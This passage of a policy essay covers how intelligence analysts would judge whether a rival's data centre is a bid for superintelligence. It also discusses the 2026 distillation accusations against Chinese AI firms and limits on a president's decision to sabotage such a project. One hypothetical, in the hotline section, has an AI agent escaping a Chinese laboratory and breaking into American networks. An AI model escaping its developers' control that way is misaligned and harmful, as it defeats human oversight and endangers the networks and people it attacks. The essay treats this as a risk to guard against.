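The site may be running consumer services such as chatbots, providing a national cloud for businesses and ministries, serving the armed forces, or trying to build superintelligence. The national cloud was the innocent explanation in Arnold's example in AI Frontiers. The analysts have learned that little data enters or leaves the site, that the army's drone command has a contract to use it, and that a defector from the company says AI agents now do most of the company's research.

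| Evidence | Consumer services | National cloud | Military applications | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 advanced chips | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Fences and armed guards | Fits, to protect trade secrets | Fits, to protect official records | Fits | Fits |
| The company stops publishing | Fits, to stop rivals copying it | Fits, if the state is now its main customer | Fits | Fits |
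| Little data enters or leaves | Poor fit | Poor fit | Fits | Fits |
| The drone command has a contract | Poor fit | Possible, if the army is one tenant | Fits | Possible, as a source of money |
| A defector says agents do most of the research | Possible, since commercial laboratories use agents too | Poor fit | Poor fit | Fits |

The chips, the guards and the company's silence fit every explanation, so they don't help the analysts choose one. Guards are normal at such sites. According to Lawfare, Congress told the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting advanced American AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The more openly governments discuss sabotage, the more reason any AI company has to guard its sites, and the less analysts can infer from that security about the work inside.

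Companies also stop publishing for business reasons. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes companies switching between releasing their models and keeping them private. Alibaba had recently moved towards keeping its models private, while Baidu had moved towards releasing its own after DeepSeek's success. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, suggests that Google hid its Gemini models' reasoning from users for fear that rivals would copy it.

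The other three pieces of evidence do separate the explanations. Some invented probabilities show how much each contributes.

| | Consumer services | National cloud | Military applications | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 40% | 30% | 25% | 5% |
| Chance of such light data traffic | 5% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of the army contract | 10% | 30% | 60% | 20% |
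| Chance of the defector's story | 30% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Result without the defector | 2% | 8% | 84% | 6% |
| Result with the defector | 4% | 6% | 64% | 26% |

The analysts multiply the numbers in each column, then scale the four results to add up to 100 per cent. This assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Military use is the most likely explanation with or without the defector's evidence, but including it raises the chance of a bid from 6 to 26 per cent.

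The grid also has a weakness that mattered less for the aluminium tubes. Its columns are supposed to exclude each other, but the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and to train a new model at night. A judgment that was correct in March could be out of date by April without any change visible by satellite.

### What each rule would catch

The times in this table are rough guesses, based partly on the months that analysts spent checking for an Iranian hoax in 2007.

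| Rule | Mistake it could catch | Time | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source review and deception check | Trusting a defector who lied or misunderstood | Two months or more | Officers who handle spies, and AI engineers |
| Separate likelihood and confidence | Treating a guess based on one man as a well-supported figure | Hours | Trained analysts and editors |
| Alternative hypotheses | Counting chips and guards as evidence of a bid | Two weeks | Specialists in data centres and in the rival's companies and army |
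| Displayed dissent | Hiding a technical objection behind "most agencies" | A few days | Agencies with AI experts of their own |
| Exact definition | Reporting a "bid" that each reader understands differently | A month | AI researchers, and officials who know what the president must decide |
| Independent review | Gaps in the argument that its writers no longer notice | Two weeks | Reviewers who know AI and did not work on the draft |

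Source review matters most here because, if the president would order sabotage at any chance above 10 per cent, the defector's account decides whether it goes ahead. Intelligence officers could check his travel and employment, as they eventually did with Curveball. They would need AI engineers to ask him which experiments the AI agents ran and who approved them. He may be honest and still wrong, because an engineer who watched AI agents take over his team's work might assume that the whole company had changed too.

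The deception check would be harder than it was for Iran, because an AI company may want to look weak to saboteurs and strong to investors. Even published test scores need checking. Lambert thinks Chinese companies approach these tests in a way that makes the companies look slightly closer to the American leaders than they are. The site's electricity use would be harder to fake, but it would show only that the chips were running.

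Separating likelihood from confidence takes almost no effort. On Directive 203's scale, 26 per cent is "unlikely" and 6 per cent is "very unlikely". The analysts could write that a bid is unlikely and then, in a separate sentence, that they have low confidence in this judgment because it depends largely on one defector. The president would then know that checking the defector's story could change the judgment.

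In the directive, ODNI calls alternative hypotheses particularly important when an improbable event could have a very large effect, as in this case. It also asks analysts to name signs that would change their minds. Heavier evening traffic would support the hypothesis that the company is running consumer services. If the company began rationing its customers' use of its models, it might be moving chips to research, or it might have too few chips.

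An agency can dissent usefully only if it knows enough about the subject. The Energy Department could challenge the CIA about the tubes because it had its own centrifuge experts, but much of the best AI expertise is in private companies. Cara Labrador of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warned, in comments the institute published, that the government cannot wait months to hire and clear people in a crisis. She suggested a reserve of AI experts who already have security clearances. Many of them would probably come from companies that compete with the suspected laboratory, so the president would need to know their interests as well as their opinions.

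Independent reviewers might notice that a draft about superintelligence never explained the army's contract. But they could not supply missing facts. Reviewers trained only in analytic standards might also miss a technical error, such as mistaking AI that writes most of a company's code for AI that runs its research.

### Deciding what counts as a bid

The other checks depend on analysts knowing what they are looking for, and superintelligence has no agreed marker. Even Hendrycks and colleagues vary their wording, describing it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" in their abstract and as AI "surpassing humans in nearly every domain" in their summary. A system slightly better than people at almost everything would fit the summary but not the abstract.

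Both wordings describe a finished system, but the analysts have to recognize an attempt to build one. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose sabotage against an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", so the analysts must also judge what the builders intend to do with the system.

A broad definition could cover any project whose owners hope to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several such projects were already under way, funded by some of the world's most powerful corporations. Analysts using this definition could report with high confidence that there were bids in more than one country, and a president might mistake a company's ordinary ambitions for an emergency.

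A narrow definition could mislead in the other direction. Suppose the analysts define a superintelligence programme as a government programme in which AI systems do research without human approval. If a company runs the site and its staff approve every major experiment, the analysts could correctly write, with high confidence, that the rival has no such programme. Yet the company could automate everything except the approvals, and it could stop requiring those within an afternoon.

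The 2007 footnote misled readers in a similar way by leaving out Iran's declared enrichment. Even so, the key judgments included an estimate of when Iran might have enough uranium for a weapon, but analysts could not give a comparable date for superintelligence.

The analysts would do better to split the question and judge separately how many chips the site has, what share of them is used for AI research, how much of that research AI agents do without people, and whether the government has ordered any of it. Experts would still disagree about which combination is dangerous, but the president could see which answers the analysts knew and which they had guessed.

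Directive 203 lets agencies write additional standards for their own work, so they could agree on such a list before a crisis. They would have to revise it as AI changed and explain each revision, or readers might mistake a new definition for new behaviour by the rival.

### The danger of being too cautious

A threat this serious is worrying even when analysts judge it "unlikely". If their 26 per cent estimate is well calibrated, about one in four sites with this evidence is a bid for superintelligence. A president who always waited for stronger evidence would miss any bid for which that evidence came too late.

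The rules could cause some of the delay. The table's estimates add up to about four months if analysts do the six checks one after another. If AI systems could get from automated research to superintelligence in six months, the president would have two months left. Analysts could save time by agreeing on definitions in advance and doing the other checks at the same time, but the source review would still take two months.

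Agencies could also report early with low confidence, as the Defense Intelligence Agency did after the bombing of Iran in June 2025, and revise later. The dismissal of that agency's director may discourage others from doing so, but waiting until they are sure would also break the rules, because the directive requires analysis to arrive in time for readers to act on it.

Oliver Guest of IAPS notes that some public sources had discussed DeepSeek's importance months before it surprised American policymakers. More caution about sources would not have helped, because the warnings were available and policymakers had apparently overlooked them. Someone assigned to develop the less popular explanation, that a company with fewer chips could nearly catch up with the leaders, might have found those warnings.

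Some critics think the agencies are already too relaxed about threats. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that they understated cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan. These critics may be right about particular threats, but an agency could satisfy them just by issuing more warnings.

### The distillation accusation

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American AI models on an industrial scale. The technique, called distillation, trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that operators used fraudulent accounts and resellers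 to hide their identities, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models.

The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy for developing AI. They were claiming both that the copying happened and that it was central to the strategy, and the evidence for the two claims is very different.

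There is good evidence of large-scale copying, though much of it comes from American companies, which can see their own records but compete with the firms they accuse. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

Reuters found evidence on the Chinese side by reviewing more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. Such papers show that distillation is common in China, but they contain little evidence about secret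 accounts.

A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Distillation is not itself illegal, and the American agencies acknowledged that it has legitimate uses. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, place restrictions on using their models' outputs to build competitors.

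People disagree much more about how important distillation was. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. The two sides may disagree less than they think, since distillation could be the largest of several causes and still account for less than half of the progress.

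Lambert doubted in February 2026 that distillation was crucial. Anthropic had attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges it reported to DeepSeek, which he thought too few to make much difference to DeepSeek's next model. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot. He estimated that those two had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (small pieces of text), enough to improve a model meaningfully. But he warned that volume is a crude measure, because training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse. The DeepSeek figure covers only what Anthropic had detected, and the agencies later alleged that DeepSeek had also distilled Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's models.

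Epoch AI called the evidence patchy and guessed that distillation might make a company's computing power go several times as far. If it went four times as far, a company with a tenth of a rival's compute would still be outmatched two and a half to one. Beren (2026), a developer, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a start, and that the big improvements come later, when the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check.

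To test the official's claim, readers would need to know how good Chinese models would have been without American outputs. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If Chinese models fell further behind American ones after the companies blocked it, that would support his argument. The baseline could be Epoch AI's estimate that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023. But Washington said in November that it would also tighten restrictions on chips, which could widen the gap on their own.

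The answer matters for preventive action, because a laboratory that depends on copying the leader will struggle to overtake it. If the official is right, Chinese companies may be closer behind than one would expect from their chips, but less likely to reach superintelligence first. That would weaken the case for sabotaging them. Lambert objects that a model trained on another model's outputs sometimes surpasses it. He notes that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, partly because the company had trained Sonnet on Opus's outputs.

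The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's role. They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and on Directive 203's scale "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. Being aware of the campaigns is also much less than controlling them. Reuters found that official Chinese documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models. Citing the advisory as proof of a state programme would drop a caveat, as officials dropped caveats in the public paper on Iraq in 2002.

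American officials have mostly discussed economic penalties. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and trade blacklisting would be possible where distillation amounted to theft. But the agencies also suggested that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. If a Chinese company trained a model on altered answers, the effect would resemble the mildest step in MAIM.

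### How American agencies assess foreign AI

Little is publicly known about how the agencies would judge a case like the invented one. In its AI plan of July 2025, the White House told the government to monitor foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* says those involved include the Energy Department, the National Security Council and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI. The Energy Department's role is promising, given its record on Iraq and Iran.

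The agencies gave AI much more space in their March 2026 threat assessment than in the previous two years, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). They called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor". They also said China was using government money, a large pool of talent and extensive data to spread the use of AI at home and abroad. Those facts would fit all four columns of the grid. Defense One observes that the agencies treated AI less as a separate threat than as something that shapes threats from known rivals. The assessment therefore gives outsiders little idea of how the agencies would recognize a bid for superintelligence.

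In December 2025 Congress created a committee of senior defence officials to forecast the development of AI and assess adversaries' progress. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for the committee's report to Congress. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would give the intelligence agencies a chief AI officer, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The bill is meant to increase the agencies' own use of AI, which would not necessarily help them understand a rival's AI. The defence committee's report could be more useful if it defines which foreign projects its members consider dangerous and Congress publishes enough of it for outside experts to challenge the definition.

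## Limits on the decision to sabotage

Suppose the analysts in the invented case find that the defector was repeating office gossip. After further checks, they tell the president there is a 5 per cent chance that the guarded data centre is a bid for superintelligence, and this is the best estimate anyone could make. The president might fully understand the estimate and still order sabotage, because it covers only how likely the threat is, and a leader has to decide how much risk the country should run.

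### How small a chance is too large

A leader in this position can make two mistakes. Sabotaging a harmless project does damage, *F*, which includes the rival's retaliation and the loss of trust. Leaving a real threat alone does damage, *M*. For simplicity, we assume for now that correct choices do no damage.

If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, sabotage has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Sabotage is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

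*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Three imaginary leaders differ in how much they fear a missed threat. Only the ratio of the two losses affects their decisions, so *F* can be 1 for all three.

| Leader | *F* | *M* | Acts above | Decision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 1 | 50% | Holds back |
| Worried | 1 | 9 | 10% | Holds back |
| Frightened | 1 | 99 | 1% | Sabotages |

All three accept the same careful estimate, but the frightened leader still chooses sabotage. In 100 such cases, this leader would sabotage 95 harmless projects, for a total harm of 95. Holding back every time would mean missing five real threats, for a total harm of 495.

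No term on Directive 203's scale would reassure such a leader, because even "almost no chance" covers 1 to 5 per cent. To lower an estimate from 5 per cent to 1, analysts would need evidence about five times as likely to turn up at a harmless site as at a dangerous one. To reach 1 per cent from the 26 per cent they estimated when they believed the defector, they would need evidence about 35 times as likely to turn up at a harmless site.

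The analysts also have to allow for being wrong. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that their whole analysis is worthless, perhaps because the rival has deceived them, and that the chance of a bid would then be 20 per cent. This alone adds 1 percentage point to the estimate, enough to bring the frightened leader to the threshold whatever else they find.

Real leaders do not write down *F* and *M*, and they may not accept the analysts' *p*. Before the 2026 attack on Iran, according to Just Security, Trump heard warnings about the consequences but preferred Netanyahu's argument that Iran would soon be too weak to keep retaliating. Netanyahu was in effect offering him a lower *F*. Confident voices compete with intelligence most easily, according to the article, when time is short and the president wants a simple decision. Agencies therefore need to estimate the consequences of sabotage as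 carefully as the threat.

### What the formula leaves out

Sabotage may fail or only delay a project. If it prevents only part of the harm, the leader should count only that part of *M*. Retaliation also weakens the case for sabotage, because it raises *F*. The thresholds below assume that sabotage prevents a fifth of the harm, that retaliation makes a false alarm ten times as harmful, or both.

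| Leader | Simple threshold | Sabotage prevents a fifth of the harm | Retaliation raises *F* to 10 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| Worried | 10% | 36% | 53% | 85% |
| Frightened | 1% | 4.8% | 9% | 34% |

With an estimate of 5 per cent, the frightened leader would still narrowly choose sabotage if it were weak, but would hold back if retaliation were severe. Both conditions are plausible between the United States and China. Sabotage could be weak because Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and retaliation could be severe because both countries have nuclear weapons.

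A state can therefore protect itself from mistaken sabotage by making its projects harder to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose formal understandings that states will not fortify their data centres, by analogy with the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. Easy sabotage may help to deter a real bid for dominance, but it also makes a nervous leader more likely to attack a harmless site.

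Attacking a project that really is dangerous can also do harm, because the victim may retaliate. If a successful attack does harm *F* whether or not the project is dangerous, the threshold becomes *F* ÷ *M*. The calm leader then never has reason to attack, the worried leader's threshold rises to 11 per cent, and the frightened leader's hardly changes.

Waiting for information can be worthwhile even for the frightened leader. With a 5 per cent chance of a real bid and the original costs, immediate sabotage has an expected cost of 0.95. Suppose that an inspection next month would clear nine in ten harmless sites and catch every real bid. Acting only on a bad result would reduce the expected cost of a false alarm to about 0.1. Waiting would then be better if the chance of a real bid succeeding in the meantime was below about 17 per cent. If the inspection also missed one real bid in ten, that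 limit would fall to about 8 per cent. A frightened leader who will not accept that a site is probably harmless may still agree to wait a month for an inspection.

The rival's leader is also weighing whether to sabotage. A leader who sabotages a rival's data centre makes similar attacks on his own more likely, and should count that in *F*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same objection to the reasoning behind an AI race, which they reject partly because a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race. They set out that reasoning as a table of payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back.

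Secrecy makes these calculations less reliable. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its systems. Both sides could then expect to win.

### An estimate before action, and a record for Congress

A president who approves a covert action must sign a finding but need not ask for an estimate. Congress could require one before a president approves sabotage. It has ordered estimates before, including the one on Iran, and Treverton suspects that the Bush administration might have preferred no estimate at all. But when Congress ordered the Iran estimate, it did not prohibit an attack in the meantime, and the estimate arrived months late.

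The National Intelligence Council can work faster by issuing a memorandum to holders, which updates an earlier estimate with new information without reassessing everything. If the agencies kept a standing estimate of each leading foreign AI programme, they might be able to update it within days. But an update can preserve an old mistake. The 2005 judgment that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons came in one of these memoranda, and a nearly final draft of the 2007 estimate repeated it.

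An estimate can delay a president who disagrees with it, but it cannot make him accept its conclusions. The Just Security article on the 2026 war therefore proposes a record that would make presidents more accountable afterwards for ignoring the agencies. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president must notify Congress when he sends American forces into hostilities, but he need not explain what the agencies thought beforehand. Under this proposal, Congress would receive a standard account of the agencies' judgments before the attack, including their confidence, the gaps in their information, any dissents, and the assumptions behind the administration's theory of success.

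The intelligence committees could later check the administration's claims against this account and against updated assessments. In March 2026, senators caught Gabbard's omission only because they had her written testimony. A required record would make such comparisons routine. The article also calls for mandatory reports on major changes in assessments, a review board independent of the Director's office, and protected channels for complaints about suppressed analysis.

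These are one writer's proposals from mid-2026, and the article concedes that they "will not stop a president determined to act". Congress would probably receive the record after the bombing had started, since the notice usually comes then. The proposals also fit open war better than sabotage, because a secret operation to spoil a training run might never count as sending forces into hostilities. Congress could close that gap by requiring the same account in every covert-action finding. The eight legislators who hear about the most sensitive operations would then at least know whether the agencies had disagreed.

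### Showing consequences beside confidence

Hadley's pie chart, with slices sized by importance, was meant for the most important and uncertain issues a president faces. Treverton describes another version, a graph that plots each event's likelihood against its importance. A bid for superintelligence would rank low on likelihood but very high on importance, while a harmless national cloud would be more likely and much less important.

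The graph would make an improbable danger hard to dismiss. That may improve judgment, but it would not necessarily restrain anyone, because a frightened leader would see his fear confirmed. For a decision about sabotage, the agencies should add the consequences of a false alarm, such as retaliation, a new round of secrecy or the end of talks, so that the president can compare the risks of acting and of not acting.

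Somebody also has to judge how bad each outcome would be. Analysts can describe what a rival might do with a superintelligence, but if they declare that outcome 99 times as bad as a mistaken attack, they have nearly made the decision for the president. They could instead print several thresholds, as in the tables above, and let the president choose. This would take only hours once the estimate existed. Treverton recommended in 2013 that the agencies experiment with such displays.

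### A second approval

Requiring a second person to approve sabotage could stop a mistake that advice alone would not. Suppose each of two officials would wrongly approve an attack on a harmless site one time in five. If they judge independently, both will approve it only one time in 25. But if each would recognize a real threat nine times in ten, both will recognize it only 81 per cent of the time, so the share of missed threats rises from 10 to 19 per cent.

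The benefit disappears if both officials rely on the same bad source, such as the defector, so the second official would need access to the original reporting and to their own technical advisers.

The second official also has to be able to refuse. In 2007 Bush listened to advisers who almost all opposed bombing the Syrian reactor, but he could have overruled them. A president can dismiss a Director of National Intelligence who will not sign. American nuclear practice has the same limit, because two people must act together to launch a missile but the president alone can order the launch. Legislators would be harder to remove, but a law giving them a veto over covert action would lead to a constitutional dispute, and they might refuse or agree for partisan reasons.

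A more modest rule would require the Director to certify only that the finding accurately states the agencies' judgments and dissents, not that the policy is sound. A president could still dismiss a Director who refused, but would have to explain the vacancy to the Senate.

### Publication

Publishing the key judgments on Iran made an open attack harder to justify, but a government cannot publish its reasons for secret sabotage without revealing the operation. It could, however, publish a regular assessment of a rival's AI programme that mentions no operation. Officials who later proposed sabotage would then have to explain, at least in private, why they disagreed with the published assessment.

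McConnell learned from 2007 to avoid unclassified key judgments, but to write key judgments with their full context anyway, because they might become public. Treverton recalls that in the 1990s the council's vice chairman and a few analysts wrote a "president's summary" that was faithful to the estimate but did not follow its structure. A similar summary for outsiders could help, and it could begin by explaining what the agencies mean by superintelligence and what they cannot see.

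Publication would also show the rival what American intelligence can and cannot detect. The rival could use that knowledge to better hide a secret bid or, if its project is harmless, to clear up a misunderstanding.

### A hotline for AI incidents

The United States and China have made some progress on talking to each other. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). At a summit in Washington that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

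The channel's purpose is still vague. In EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Elias Mercer noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Senator Maria Cantwell made a more detailed proposal in October, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). She wanted a secure line like the one between Washington and Moscow, for use when a major malfunction or loss of control over an AI system threatened either country.

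A hotline could prevent some false alarms. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into American networks, a quick call might persuade Washington that Beijing had not ordered an attack. A hotline would be less useful when one government suspected another of a secret bid for superintelligence. The accused government would deny the project whether or not it existed, so the denial would be weak evidence unless it could be checked. A government that carried out covert sabotage would also have reason to deny it, and lying about it over the hotline would make its next honest call harder to believe.

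Bessent announced another agreement after the leaders met in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". That rule may prevent an automated war, but it would not have stopped the invasion of Iraq or either attack on Iran, because presidents ordered all three.

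### Notice and inspection

States could also tell each other about large training runs in advance, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to do for long-range missile launches. Suppose developers declare 90 per cent of harmless runs but only 20 per cent of secret bids, and analysts initially put the chance that a run is a secret bid at 5 per cent. A declaration should lower that estimate to about 1.2 per cent, while the discovery of an undeclared run should raise it to about 30 per cent. Most harmless projects would become safer, but the 10 per cent whose owners forgot or refused to declare them would be in more danger.

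A saboteur could also use notice of a training run to time an attack. Companies might accept that risk if the other side had promised not to attack declared projects, but a leader who feared a breakthrough might break the promise. Governments would have to keep changing the size of run that requires notice, because the computation needed for a given model keeps falling. The ABC News account of the September agreement mentions neither notice of training runs nor inspections.

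Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as a model for the inspections they want states to demand. Under the treaty, countries let unarmed foreign aircraft photograph their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. Aerial photographs can show buildings and cooling towers, but not what the chips inside are computing. A human inspector inside could learn that, but might also leave with the company's secrets.

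Hendrycks and colleagues propose an AI inspector, an idea they call "speculative but increasingly plausible". It would examine code and commands on the site and report only whether the facility was complying, without revealing how the company's models worked. Each side would need to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector, and that the code it examined was the code actually running. The two governments could build and test it together, but they would not have time to do so in a crisis.

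Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would let states disable a project together. Such a switch could give the rival a say before anyone stopped its project. It would prevent a mistaken attack only if both states also gave up unilateral sabotage. The switch would also be an attractive target for hackers.

### Agreeing on what is forbidden

Notice and inspections both depend on a shared definition of a dangerous project, and the September agreement shows how easily wording can cause misunderstanding. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com, explains that the White House described a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government called them "AI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but strategists use almost the same word for a system far beyond human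 ability. A Chinese analyst who read that an American agency was funding "SI" could mistake an ordinary chatbot project for a bid for dominance.

The two governments could begin with things they can measure. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that their new dialogue will cover ways of testing models. If both sides used the same tests, they could at least agree on what a given model can do. They would still have to decide which results, or how much unsupervised AI research, to forbid. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, so an agreed ban seems unlikely soon.

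### How the limits compare

A useful limit on sabotage should work within days and apply even to secret operations. Ideally, it would also bind a leader who wants to ignore it and that leader's allies.

| Limit | Works in days? | Works in secret? | Binds an unwilling leader? | Binds allies? | Maturity in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before action | Only as an update | Yes | Can only delay | No | Congress required one on Iran, but action did not have to wait for it |
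| Record for Congress | Yes | Yes, if classified | No, but raises the later cost | No | Published proposal |
| Consequences beside confidence | Yes | Yes | No | No | Suggestion published in 2013 |
| Second approval | Yes | Yes | Only if the leader cannot dismiss the second person | No | Covert-action law requires only the president's approval |
| Publication | Only if done in advance | No | No, but raises the political cost | No, but may influence them | Occasional practice |
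| Hotline | Yes | Partly, because denials are hard to check | No | No | Agreed, with few public details |
| Notice of training runs | Yes, once routine | No | No | Only if they join | Idea |
| Inspection | Yes, if inspectors are already in place | Partly | No, but may remove the reason to attack | Only if they trust the results | Idea, with the AI version still speculative |
| Agreed definition | Yes, if written beforehand | Yes | No | Only if they adopt it | Talks on testing, but no definition |

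Every limit fails the last test or depends on the allies' consent. The United States has had some control over allies' attacks when they needed American help. In 2008, Bush could refuse Israel the bombs and airspace it wanted for a raid on Iran. An ally sabotaging a data centre with AI hackers would need neither, and the victim might blame the United States anyway.

More potential saboteurs also mean more chances for a mistake. Suppose five allied governments each have a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a harmless site badly enough to attack it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them attacks is 41 per cent. If they also differ in how much they fear a missed threat, an attack requires only enough evidence to convince the most fearful government. An American president could ask allies to share their evidence and consult before acting, and could withhold intelligence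 on targets from those that refused. But an ally may share its evidence and still attack, as Israel did when it showed Bush its photographs of the Syrian reactor and then bombed it without his agreement.
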